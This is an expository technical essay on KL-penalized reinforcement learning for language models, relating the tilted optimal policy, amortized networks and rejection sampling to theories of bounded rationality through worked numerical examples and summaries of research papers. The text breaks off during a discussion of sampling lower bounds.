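# KL penalties and the computation of trained policy networks

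## The KL penalty, its optimum and amortized networks

A KL penalty is a term in the training objective of many AI systems, especially language models. It lowers a model's score as its output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Too much reinforcement learning damages the model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that repeat text, switch languages, or produce mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. The penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, which is usually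 a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward stands in for human preferences, used such a penalty as of 2026.

The same formula appears in the study of bounded rationality, which concerns decision-making by agents with limited time, memory and computing power. One school models these agents as maximizing utility minus a KL term, which it interprets as the resources used in deliberating. On that reading, a language model trained with a KL penalty looks like a decision-maker that limits its deliberation. Whether it is one depends on what the formula determines and on how a trained network computes its answers.

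### The objective and its optimum

Write y for an output, r(y) for its reward, π(y) for the probability that the model in training (the policy) gives it, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

with the sum running over all outputs. It is an average log ratio, taken over the outputs that the policy itself produces, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided. An output that the policy produces often and the reference model almost never adds a great deal to it, while an output that the policy has dropped adds next to nothing. Programmers rarely compute the whole sum. They sample an output, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces that language models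 read and write) under each model, and take the difference.

The penalized objective is

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E[r] is the average reward under the policy and the penalty weight β is the reward given up per nat of divergence. With β at zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or shares it among several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that a better reward would not cure it, because even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would favor a model with one thing to say.

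Any positive β gives a different answer, and a few lines of algebra find it. Define

Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )  and  π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

The distribution π* is the reference model's distribution with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Its usual description is "tilted". Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

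r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z.

Now put the right-hand side in place of r in the objective. The terms in log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β log Z.

The last term depends on the reward, the reference model and β, and is the same for every policy. So the only way to raise J is to reduce the divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence reaches zero only when its two arguments are identical, so π* is the only policy that maximizes J, and the maximum value is β log Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for whole trajectories, the sequences of states that an agent passes through on a task, so the result does not require the output to be one short answer.

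Two KL divergences are easy to confuse here. KL(π‖π_ref) appears in the objective and measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the reference model. KL(π‖π*) measures how far the policy still is from the optimum, π*. Korbak and colleagues give the second a Bayesian meaning. They treat the reference model as a prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and π* as the posterior. On this interpretation, reinforcement learning with the KL penalty is variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting the parameters of a more convenient distribution.

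### A worked example

Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly with probability 0.001, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. The tilted optimum multiplies the reference probability of a right answer by exp(10), about 22,026, and that of a wrong answer by exp(0) = 1, then divides both by the normalizing constant Z. Here Z is 0.001 × 22,026 + 0.999, or about 23.03, so the tilted optimum gives the right answer with probability 22.03/23.03, about 0.957.

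*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that can be used to check this calculation. The optimum multiplies the reference odds of a better output over a worse one by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. Here that factor is 22,026, so odds of 1 to 999 become about 22 to 1, which is a probability of 0.957, as before. The divergence from the reference model is 0.957 × log(957) + 0.043 × log(0.0434), or 6.57 − 0.14 = 6.43 nats. Grouping all the wrong answers together doesn't affect the result, because they share a reward and so keep the same proportions relative to one another.

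The table shows how the objective behaves for four policies on this problem. The last column gives the gap between each policy's objective and the optimum. By the identity above, this gap must equal β · KL(π‖π*).

| Policy | Probability of right answer | KL from reference (nats) | Penalized reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.313 |
| Right half the time | 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.224 | 0.090 |
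| Tilted optimum | 0.957 | 6.43 | 0.314 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 6.91 | 0.309 | 0.004 |

A policy that is always right scores slightly worse than the optimum. The last four percentage points of accuracy add 0.043 to the average reward, but they also add 0.48 nats of KL divergence, which increases the penalty by 0.048 at this weight.

The result is very sensitive to β. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the optimum's chance of a right answer to 0.13, and halving it to 0.05 raises that chance to 0.999998. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a penalty weight means little without the scale of the reward. Jia and colleagues used weights of 0.001 and 0.005 with reward gaps between 1 and 5. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used a weight of 2 with a reward model whose scores ran from −43 to about 18.

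### One function for many inputs

The example has a single problem, but a language model gets a new prompt every time, so Lambert writes the objective as an average over prompts x. Each prompt is a separate optimization problem with its own constant Z(x) and its own optimum.

The KL-penalized objective can be solved separately for each prompt. A program generates candidates from the reference model, scores them, and keeps or discards each one so that those it keeps follow the tilted optimum. This is search at answer time, and it starts over with each new prompt. The alternative is to train one network on many prompts and then run it directly on each new one. Researchers call this amortization, after the accounting practice of spreading a cost over many periods.

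*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the general definition. An amortized method addresses a family of problems, each of which is to find the y that minimizes some f(y; x), where the context x distinguishes one problem from another. It trains a model to predict the solution from the context alone, using a loss averaged over a probability distribution of contexts. This can work because similar problems tend to have similar solutions, which a solver that starts afresh on each problem cannot exploit. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it never uses f after training, and semi-amortized if it still uses f, typically to improve a first guess in several steps. Policies in reinforcement learning are mostly fully amortized. A language model that answers a prompt directly, without running a reward model, is also fully amortized.

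The saving can be enormous. In one of Amos's examples, a network trained on images of handwritten digits solved a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds. Solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. But somebody has to pay for the training first. If training costs C, a separate optimization costs s per input and the network costs n per input, then amortization is the cheaper course once the number of inputs exceeds

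C / (s − n).

Kim and colleagues worked out this figure for samplers whose target is exactly the tilted optimum of the KL-penalized objective. They used diffusion models that produce a sequence by filling in masked positions over several steps. The sampler runs several unfinished sequences in parallel and at intervals copies the promising ones and drops the rest, based on a forecast of each sequence's final reward. The standard way to make this forecast is to complete each unfinished sequence at random and score the result, at every step. Kim and colleagues instead trained a small network to make the forecast.

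| Task | Seconds per sample, forecast by sampling | Seconds per sample, learned forecast | Training (hours) | Samples needed to repay training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design | 109.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 202 |
| DNA sequence design | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1,716 |
| Toxic text generation | 1.9 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 56,727 |
| Language model alignment | 6.8 | 3.9 | 55.0 | 67,940 |

The spread comes mostly from how much compute the reward takes. Scoring a protein takes far longer than a pass through the model that generates it, so a network that avoids most of the scoring soon saves more compute than its training took. The network saves less when scoring is fast, and the paper acknowledges that search at answer time takes less compute overall for someone who wants only a few thousand aligned texts. These figures are for partial amortization, though, because the learned forecast replaces only one component.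 The sampler still runs its parallel sequences and calls the reward at the end.

Astronomers have measured full amortization, in which a network goes directly from data to answer without a search. *VROOM-SBI* (2026), on the polarization of radio sources, reports that one network for the simplest model took 4.4 to 6.4 hours to train and saved that much time after 165 to 220 pixels of an image. The full set of twenty networks needed 11,700 to 15,500 pixels, about a third of one field of view. These estimates compare hours on graphics processors with hours on ordinary processors. In *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026), on pairs of stars that pass in front of each other, training required about as many runs of the physical model as a conventional analysis of a single pair. The trained network took 0.45 milliseconds per pair, compared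 with about 45 hours on 80 processor cores for the conventional analysis. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) includes a toy problem on networks of nodes and links. Training took 38 minutes, while conventional sampling took 33 minutes for all 500 test cases, so amortization was still slightly slower over the whole test set.

The calculations for language models are rougher. *ML-Agent* (2025) describes a language-model agent for machine-learning engineering that cost about $323 before it did any work, including $29 for reinforcement learning. The paper estimates that a few thousand task runs typically recoup this cost, compared with using prompted agents that cost more per run. Those agents do not sample from the same optimum, so the estimate reflects running costs more than the cost of obtaining a given distribution. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) uses the large language model BLOOM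 as an illustration. Training it used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, after which generating a piece of text uses less energy than boiling water for a cup of tea.

Break-even figures don't account for quality. A shared network may do worse on a particular input than a separate optimization would, a loss called the amortization gap. The saving also may not extend to inputs unlike those in training.

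### Functions and the programs that compute them

In the ideal case, the search procedure and the trained network have the same output probabilities for every prompt, so they are different algorithms that compute the same function. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) builds a theory of rationality on this distinction. It defines an agent function as an abstract mapping from everything an agent has perceived so far to an action, and an agent program as code that implements such a function on a particular machine, one finite step at a time. Some agent functions can't be implemented on a given machine because it can't compute the right actions in time. In the paper's chess example, a program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move in each position, but on a personal computer under tournament rules it would run out of time. The agent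 function it actually implements is therefore one that loses on time, not one that plays the best moves.

Their standard of good design, bounded optimality, therefore applies to programs. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected value that the machine can run. In a simple case, each available procedure has a quality q and a running time t, each unit of time reduces the value by c, and the best choice is the procedure with the largest q − c·t. The KL-penalized objective has the same form, a benefit minus a weighted penalty, but it penalizes KL(π‖π_ref), which is a property of two distributions, rather than running time, which is a property of a program on a machine.

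In the worked example, a program could produce the right answer with probability 0.957 by drawing from the reference model and rejecting most of the samples, which takes about 957 draws on average, or by running a network whose parameters already encode the tilted probabilities. J has the same value for both because it depends only on output probabilities, not on the number of operations. Korbak and colleagues similarly treat choosing a target distribution and approximating it as separate problems, either of which can go wrong alone. They present rejection sampling and penalized reinforcement learning as two approaches to the same posterior. Any link between KL divergence and computation must therefore come from a further premise about how an agent gets from π_ref to π*.

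### Where the bounded-rationality label might go

The idea of bounded rationality goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed a decision-maker with a complete ordering of preferences and the skill to calculate which available action ranked highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon wanted to replace this with a kind of rationality that fitted the information and "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms", which made limits on computation part of the definition of a rational choice. He suggested that people look for an option that is good enough and then stop. For two middle-game chess positions, he estimated that a player who looks only for clearly winning lines needs to examine fewer than 100 variations out of roughly 10^24. The term now covers a wide range of theories, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia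 of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, most of them differ from standard decision theory in their interest in the processes and algorithms behind a choice. Simon also described research on learning as the study of how storing information from one problem makes similar problems easier later, which is close to what amortization means.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, also address limits on time, energy, memory and computational effort. Their decision-maker starts with prior probabilities over the options. Deliberation changes these to the probabilities that maximize expected utility minus 1/α times the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities. They call this divergence the "Information Cost". The formula is the same as J, with utility as the reward, the prior as the reference model and 1/α as β. Their worked example uses α = 10.

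If the label "boundedly rational" comes with the formula, it could describe three things in the training of a language model. The first is the optimum, π*, which the reward, the reference model and β determine before training begins. Somebody might call it boundedly rational simply because it gives up reward to stay near a prior. The second is the training process, a physical computation with a budget of prompts, sampled outputs and parameter updates, which can end well short of π*. Common algorithms also clip large updates and rescale the reward signal, so, as Jia and colleagues caution, their actual updates need not match the idealized target. The third is the trained network, a set of fixed parameters that turns a prompt into probabilities without further use of the reward or β.

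An experiment by Jia and colleagues shows that training runs can differ much more than their optima do. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on mathematics problems in three runs, with ratios of reward gap to penalty weight of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Even at the lowest ratio, the optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 10^87, so all three optima are right practically every time on any problem that the reference model has a realistic chance of solving. The optima can therefore explain almost none of the differences between the runs. Accuracy levelled off earlier at the higher ratios, and the lowest ratio led to slower learning and a lower final accuracy.

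In the worked example, a training run that stopped when the policy was right half the time would leave a network 0.9 nats from the optimum. Its KL divergence from the reference model would be 2.76 nats, compared with 6.43 nats at the optimum, but it would do the same work per token as a network of the same design that had reached the optimum. Views differ on whether the KL term still measures the effort of deciding once a network has learned to answer directly, and on whether "boundedly rational" then describes the training process, the learned policy or neither.

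## The view that KL divergence measures the cost of deliberation

Ortega and colleagues hold that the KL term measures the effort of deciding, so deliberation takes more effort the further it moves an agent's choice probabilities from its prior. This is more than a choice of words, because they derive the KL term from a model of search and have an algorithm that carries out the search and produces exactly the tilted optimum.

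### Interrupted deliberation

Ortega and colleagues argue that subtracting the effort of deliberation from an agent's utility doesn't fully account for that effort. Suppose a policy π has utility U(π), and finding and evaluating it takes effort C(π). A perfectly rational agent maximizes U(π), while an agent that reasons about its own effort would maximize U(π) − C(π). But the second agent is still looking for the exact maximum of a function over all policies, and this search takes effort that C leaves out. Subtracting that effort too gives another function to maximize, which takes further effort, and so on without end. The problem also tends to get harder at each level.

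They conclude that no agent can fully account for its own resources of deliberation. An agent may still reason about its costs to some extent, as a chess player does when deciding how long to spend on a move, but such reasoning can't define bounded rationality. The objection has less force against Russell and Subramanian. Their bounded-optimal program is the best one for its machine whether or not anyone has worked that out, so the program doesn't need to weigh the costs of its own deliberation.

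Ortega and colleagues instead propose interrupted deliberation. The agent tries to maximize only U, but its resources run out at a moment it cannot foresee, and it has to act on whatever policy it has reached. They model this as a game of incomplete information, in which a player lacks some of the facts that determine its payoff. Nature secretly picks one penalty function from a set. The agent works through solutions to U − C₁, U − C₂ and so on, in order of increasing penalty, and doesn't learn which penalty applied until the computation stops. An outside observer who sees the final choice could describe it as a deliberate trade of utility against penalty. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, make the same assumption and say that, to the observer, the interrupted planner appears to maximize expected utility minus the KL term.

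This removes the regress, since nothing inside the model calculates C. It doesn't yet give a reason to prefer the KL divergence to any other penalty. Ortega and colleagues themselves point out that for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy maximizes, so an observer will always find some penalty that fits. The justification for the KL form has to come from an account of what the agent does before the interruption.

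### The search model

They describe deliberation as a search through a set that has no structure to exploit, and compare it to looking for a long straw in a huge, disordered pile. A person can measure every straw if there are only a few, but with a great many, there is no obvious way to do better than pulling out straws at random until one is long enough.

In the formal model, B is the set of points that the agent might inspect and A, a part of B, is the target. In each round the agent draws a point at random from B. It stops if the point lies in A and draws again if it doesn't. Each draw succeeds with probability Pr(A|B), so the average number of draws is

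E[N] = 1 / Pr(A|B).

A target that makes up a thousandth of B takes a thousand draws on average, whether B contains ten thousand points or ten billion.

Ortega and colleagues then look for a measure of the cost of such a search, and they require three properties of it:

- **Functional form.** The cost is a continuous function f of the probability Pr(A|B) and depends on nothing else.
- **Additivity.** If the agent narrows a large set down to B and then narrows B down to A, the two costs add up to the cost of going straight to A.
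- **Monotonicity.** A less probable target costs more.

The probabilities of successive narrowings multiply, so additivity requires f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). The only functions that satisfy this and also rise as the probability falls are multiples of −log p. The cost of the search is therefore

−(1/α) · log Pr(A|B) = (1/α) · log E[N],

where α is any positive constant.

So the cost is the logarithm of the number of draws, because costs have to be additive. On this measure, going from 1 draw to 1,000 costs as much as going from 1,000 to 1,000,000. But if every draw takes the same time, the second increase takes 1,000 times as long as the first. Searching in stages can also save time without changing the logarithmic cost. Suppose an agent's target is one point in a thousand, inside a region that takes up a tenth of the set. Drawing from the whole set takes 1,000 draws. If the agent could find the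 region first and then draw only from there, it would need 10 draws and then 100. The logarithms of 10 and 100 add up to the logarithm of 1,000, so the cost is the same, but the agent makes 110 draws instead of 1,000.

In an earlier paper, *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) give a physical reason for the logarithm. They imagine a box at constant temperature T with a single gas molecule in it. A piston pushes the molecule into a fraction p of the original volume. This takes work −kT · ln p, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so every halving of the volume takes the same amount. They argue that any real agent is a physical system, and that a change in what it knows is also a change in its physical state, with a cost proportional to the information gained. The constant of proportionality differs between devices, and is larger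 for a railway train than for a molecule. It must also account for everything else a particular brain or computer uses, so the argument supports the shape of the cost curve much better than it supports any prediction about running time.

One step remains, from sets to probabilities of choice. Ortega and colleagues represent the prior Q as the region that the agent searches and the final distribution P as the part of that region it will accept. Each option x occupies some of both. The total cost then splits exactly in two:

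total cost = Σ P(x) · c(x) + (1/α) · KL(P‖Q),

where c(x) is what the search would cost if the agent knew beforehand that it would end up choosing x. The KL term is the extra cost of not knowing. They define the utility of x as −c(x) plus a constant. Minimizing the total cost is then the same as maximizing expected utility minus (1/α) · KL, which is the penalized objective J with β = 1/α. The derivation prices the whole search at (1/α) · log E[N], and the KL term is one part of that price.

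### The rejection sampler

The search has a direct implementation in rejection sampling. For a language model, the procedure draws an output y from the reference model and accepts it with probability

exp( (r(y) − r_max) / β ),

where r_max is the highest reward that any output can get. After a rejection it draws again. Ortega and colleagues prove that accepted outputs follow the tilted optimum exactly. A cutoff above r_max would also give the right distribution, but with more draws, and a cutoff below it would not be valid.

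In the worked example, r_max is 1 and β is 0.1. The sampler accepts every right answer and accepts a wrong one with probability exp(−10), about 0.000045. Each draw therefore ends the search with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000045, or 0.001045, and the expected number of draws is the inverse, about 957. Right answers make up 0.001/0.001045 of the accepted outputs, or 95.7%, the same share as in the tilted optimum. The number of draws varies considerably between searches, and a 99% chance of an acceptance requires about 4,400.

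The procedure has several properties we would want in a model of limited deliberation. It never computes the constant Z or lists all the options. It accepts the first option that passes, which makes it a randomized version of Simon's search for something good enough. It can also examine many draws in parallel and return any that it accepts. Prior knowledge shortens the search, down to a single draw if the prior puts all its probability on the best option. The number of draws also doesn't depend on how finely the options are divided. A right answer with a thousand equally good wordings takes no more draws than one with a single wording, if the combined probability is the same.

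Ortega and colleagues tested this on a million options. They squared evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, assigned the results to the options at random as utilities, and used a uniform prior. They ran 300 searches at each setting of α. Average utility rose with α at a diminishing rate, while the number of options inspected rose roughly in proportion to α. The formula for the expected number of draws gives about 19 at α = 10, where average utility is 0.89, compared with 0.33 for an option picked at random. At α = 100 it gives about 199 draws, and average utility is 0.99. Finding the best option would mean evaluating all million. With a billion options and the same spread of utilities, the search at α = 10 would still take about 19 draws.

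However, the sampler only loosely matches the idea of interrupted deliberation. Its acceptance rule contains α, so α must be set before the first draw, and the search ends when the sampler accepts an option, not when a budget runs out.

### Expected draws and KL divergence

The tilted optimum in the worked example is 6.43 nats from the reference model, and exp(6.43) is about 620. The sampler needs 957 draws, about half as many again. The definitions of Z and π* give the exact relation:

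log E[N] = KL(π*‖π_ref) + (r_max − E[r]) / β,

where E[r] is the average reward under the tilted optimum. In the example this is 6.43 + 0.043/0.1 = 6.86, and exp(6.86) is 957. An average reward can't exceed the highest reward, so the last term is never negative, and the expected number of draws can never be less than exp(KL). That last term is also the average of the option-specific costs c(x) in the split above, multiplied by α.

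Multiplying the relation by β and rearranging gives the view in its most exact form:

r_max − J(π*) = β · log E[N].

The best penalized reward is lower than the best reward by β times the logarithm of the number of draws. In the example, β is 0.1 and the logarithm is 6.86, so the best penalized reward is 0.314, which is 0.686 below the best reward of 1.

The same inequality follows from ratios of probabilities. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over outputs from the tilted optimum. The expected number of draws equals the largest value of that ratio, which researchers call a coverage coefficient because it measures how well the reference model covers what the target produces. Since an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

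*On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers* (2024) proves that the largest ratio is a lower bound on the expected number of draws, E[N], for every procedure that takes independent draws from the reference distribution, decides when to stop without seeing later draws, and returns the draw it stopped at, so a cleverer stopping rule would not help. The bound follows in the example because the chance of stopping at draw k with a right answer is at most the chance of reaching draw k multiplied by 0.001. Summed over all k, this gives at most 0.001 × E[N]. The procedure has to return a right answer with probability 0.957, so E[N] must be at least 957. This result tightens an earlier bound of exp(KL).

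How much weaker depends on the penalty weight. The table repeats the calculation for four values of β.

| Penalty weight β | Probability of right answer | KL from reference (nats) | exp(KL) | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999998 | 6.91 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.957 | 6.43 | 620 | 957 |
| 0.2 | 0.129 | 0.51 | 1.7 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 1.01 | 7.3 |

At β = 0.2 the optimum is only half a nat from the reference model, yet the sampler needs 129 draws, because it must return a right answer 13% of the time and each right answer takes about a thousand draws to find. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios, so a long search that the agent makes only occasionally adds little to it. It is a good guide to the number of draws only when the optimum nearly always gets close to the highest reward.

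exp(KL) is the right figure for a related task, importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from draws of another, weighting each draw by the ratio of its two probabilities. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate under fairly general conditions. The threshold is sharp on a logarithmic scale, so the result is most informative when the divergence is large. An agent would need a similar number of draws to predict how the tilted optimum would perform without producing an output from it.

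### Elementary computations and other resources

Decisions can be reached without random draws, and *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) gives a version of the theory that doesn't rely on them. It defines a bounded rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility while keeping its average KL divergence from a prior below a fixed limit. Gottwald and Braun argue that the limit can stand for time, energy or any other resource, because "any resource must be monotone in processed information". They don't prove this claim, and it has counterexamples.

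Gottwald and Braun (2019) gave a fuller argument a year later in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*. They start from the idea that deciding means eliminating alternatives. Their smallest step, an elementary computation, moves some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, for example by changing probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3. This is the reverse of an operation in welfare economics that reduces inequality by transferring income from a richer person to a poorer one. When the prior is not uniform, they divide the options into cells of equal prior probability and apply the same comparison to the cells. A decision-making process is then any sequence of these steps that leads from the prior to a final distribution, and a cost function is any function of the distribution that increases with each step.

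Many cost functions qualify, but the KL divergence is special in how it treats decisions made in stages. An agent can choose among eight equally likely options by halving the set three times. The KL divergence for the whole decision is log 8, exactly three times the log 2 for each halving. For a broad family of other cost functions, the value for the whole decision is at least the sum of the values for its stages, so an agent might lower the total by splitting the decision up. Gottwald and Braun prove that only multiples of the KL divergence add up exactly, and they suggest interpreting it as the minimum processing cost, which no better strategy can remove. They write that it is still unclear when a cost function can be written as a multiple of KL plus some nonnegative remainder.

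The other main result is more secure. As α increases, the tilted optimum moves away from the prior, and every one of these cost functions increases, not only the KL divergence. The optima for smaller values of α form a continuous path from the prior, and each point on it gives the best possible trade-off between utility and KL cost. Interruption makes good sense for an agent that moves along this path, more than it does for the rejection sampler.

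All of this concerns functions of probability distributions. The number of operations they correspond to depends on the procedure, as Gottwald and Braun acknowledge with the example of looking something up in a list. Checking a million entries one by one takes about 500,000 comparisons on average. If the list is sorted, repeated halving takes about 20. Both procedures reduce uncertainty by 13.8 nats. For a fixed procedure, a greater reduction takes more work, but halving a sorted list of a million takes far fewer comparisons than checking a thousand entries one by one, even though it reduces uncertainty more.

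### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

Research on language models has since given the search model a practical use. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study methods that improve a model's answers at inference time without changing its parameters. In their framework, a program can sample outputs from the reference model, observe their probabilities, and use a reward model to score them. They measure computation by the number of these queries, which corresponds to N, whereas Ortega and colleagues use log N.

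Best-of-N, the simplest of these methods, draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. In the worked example, with a perfect reward model, it succeeds if at least one draw is right, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N, or 62% for N = 957. It needs 3,136 draws to match the tilted optimum's 95.7% success rate, because it keeps drawing after it has found a right answer, while the rejection sampler stops.

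Real reward models have errors, and the chance of drawing an output that the reward model badly overrates grows with N. Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss from best-of-N, relative to a chosen target policy, that has two parts. The first shrinks as exp(−N/C), where C is the coverage coefficient, so best-of-N needs at least on the order of C draws to compete with the target. The second grows as the square root of N times the reward model's typical error. Poor coverage therefore increases both the number of draws needed and the damage from reward model errors.

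More computation can't fully make up for this. For any method in the framework, Huang and colleagues construct problems on which the loss is at least a quarter of √C̄ times the reward model's error, however many queries the method makes. C̄ is a milder measure of coverage than C, because it is the average ratio of probabilities under the target, while C is the largest ratio. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also proves a worst-case bound on the loss. This bound rises in proportion to the largest ratio and then levels off.

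In their experiments, accuracy depended on the reward model's quality. On grade-school mathematics with the small language model Phi-3-Mini, choosing the best of 8,192 answers left accuracy 5.6% below the reference model's with the smallest of four reward models and 13.1% above it with the largest.

Huang and colleagues also warn that rejection sampling from the tilted optimum can take as many as exp(R/β) draws, where R is the range of the reward. In the worked example that would be 22,026 draws, but the actual figure is 957 because the reference model already gives the right answer one time in a thousand, so no probability ratio can exceed 1,000. With a weaker reference model, the number of draws would approach 22,026. Partly for this reason, they prefer a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared deviations of the probability ratio from 1. The optimum under this penalty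 has ratios of roughly R/β at most. At the same weight of 0.1, it would raise the probability of a right answer only from 0.001 to 0.011, and a rejection sampler would need 11 draws. A designer who wants to limit the number of draws would do better with this penalty than with KL.

### The assumptions behind the cost reading

The link between KL divergence and effort holds when the set of options has no structure the agent can use. Ortega and colleagues state this condition for their example of a pile of straws, where the searcher cannot sort or group the options. They also acknowledge that the exact relation between their information constraints and the usual measures of computation (time and memory) "is not known", and they leave extending the theory to programs for future work.

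The lower bounds on the number of draws also assume that drawing from the prior is the only way to get a candidate. A person multiplying two numbers on paper constructs the answer instead of guessing products until one checks out, and the bounds don't limit how quickly a procedure can do this. Huang and colleagues treat the reference model as a black box for the sake of their proofs, and they suggest that further research could look inside it, for example by using its learned representations.

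Finally, the agent must be able to query the reward while it decides. The rejection sampler needs the reward of every candidate and the maximum reward, and best-of-N needs N scores for each prompt. A language model that answers directly is fully amortized in Amos's sense and does not query the reward after training.

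## The view that the cost is paid in training

The rejection sampler repeats its whole search for every answer, but a trained language model does not. One reply is that the model's developers ran the search earlier, during training. On this view, that search was the deliberation, the parameters store its result, and the finished network counts as boundedly rational because the search produced it.

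### Fine-tuning on accepted samples

Ortega turned his search model into a training procedure in Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, a note he last revised in October 2024. Because rejection sampling is quick at a low inverse temperature and slow at a high one, he approaches the target in small steps. With α as the inverse temperature of a single step and 1/β as the target, the procedure runs as follows:

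1. Draw outputs from the current model, accepting each with probability exp(α(r − r_max)), until N have passed.
2. Check whether all N would also pass at the target inverse temperature. If so, stop.
3. Otherwise fine-tune the model on the N accepted outputs, which means adjusting its parameters to make them more probable. Then start again with the new model as the prior.

Ortega calls the final distribution "our bounded-rational policy", so here the label belongs to the trained model.

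If each round of fine-tuning reproduced the distribution of accepted outputs exactly, a step at α = 1 in the worked example would multiply the odds of a right answer by e. Ten steps would multiply them by exp(10), which gives the tilted optimum for β = 0.1. The table shows such a run.

| Step | Right answers before the step | Right answers among accepted samples | Draws per accepted sample | Batches of 100 with no right answer |
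|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.27% | 2.7 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.27% | 0.73% | 2.7 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 2.0% | 2.7 | 14% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 5.2% | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 29% | 52% | 1.8 | 0% |
| 10 | 89% | 96% | 1.1 | 0% |

With batches of 100, the ten steps take about 2,100 draws in total. Getting 100 answers from the tilted optimum by rejection sampling takes about 95,700 draws.

The saving depends on the assumption of exact fine-tuning, and the last column shows why that assumption fails. The first batch comes from about 271 draws, and the reference model gives a right answer once in a thousand, so in 76% of cases the batch contains no right answer. All wrong answers earn the same reward, so such a batch is just a sample of the reference model's usual mistakes, and fine-tuning on it does not train the model to favor the right answer. In another 21% of cases the batch contains a single right answer,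 which makes its share of right answers 1%, almost four times the share the step requires.

A 95% chance of at least one right answer in the first batch requires about 1,100 accepted samples, or 3,000 draws. Sampling from the reference model without an acceptance test would require the same number of draws. Small steps let the model improve with few samples once it has right answers to learn from, but they don't help it find the first one. They would help more if wrong answers earned partial credit, because the early batches could then favor answers that were nearly right.

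The stopping rule also makes the result depend on the batch size. At the target temperature a wrong answer almost never passes, so training stops only when every answer in a batch is right. Under exact fine-tuning, a model that had reached the tilted optimum would pass this check 19% of the time with N = 100 and 85% with N = 10. Training therefore tends to go past the optimum with larger batches and often stops before reaching it with small ones.

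The note covers a model that generates whole texts without a prompt. Ortega warns that the same training would bias a model that responds to a user's text, because users don't choose their prompts to suit the reward function.

### A lower bound on sampling

The difficulty of sampling a first success is a general problem. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) ask how many outputs a learner must generate to find a good policy under the KL-penalized objective. Their learner uses a sampling oracle, an idealized device that returns one output per call, along with d numbers, called features, that describe it. The weak version of the oracle samples only from the reference model. The strong version accepts any parameters the learner proposes and samples from the corresponding policy. Each policy multiplies the reference probabilities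 by the exponential of 1/β times a weighted sum of the features, and the learner must find the weights. A separate oracle returns rewards. Foster et al. measure computation by the number of calls to the sampling oracle.

The learner must come within ε of the best penalized reward. In its informal version, the result is that on some problems this takes at least on the order of

min{ C, exp(R/β) }

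calls, where C is the coverage coefficient of the tilted optimum and R is the maximum reward. C can never exceed exp(R/β), so this amounts to C calls.

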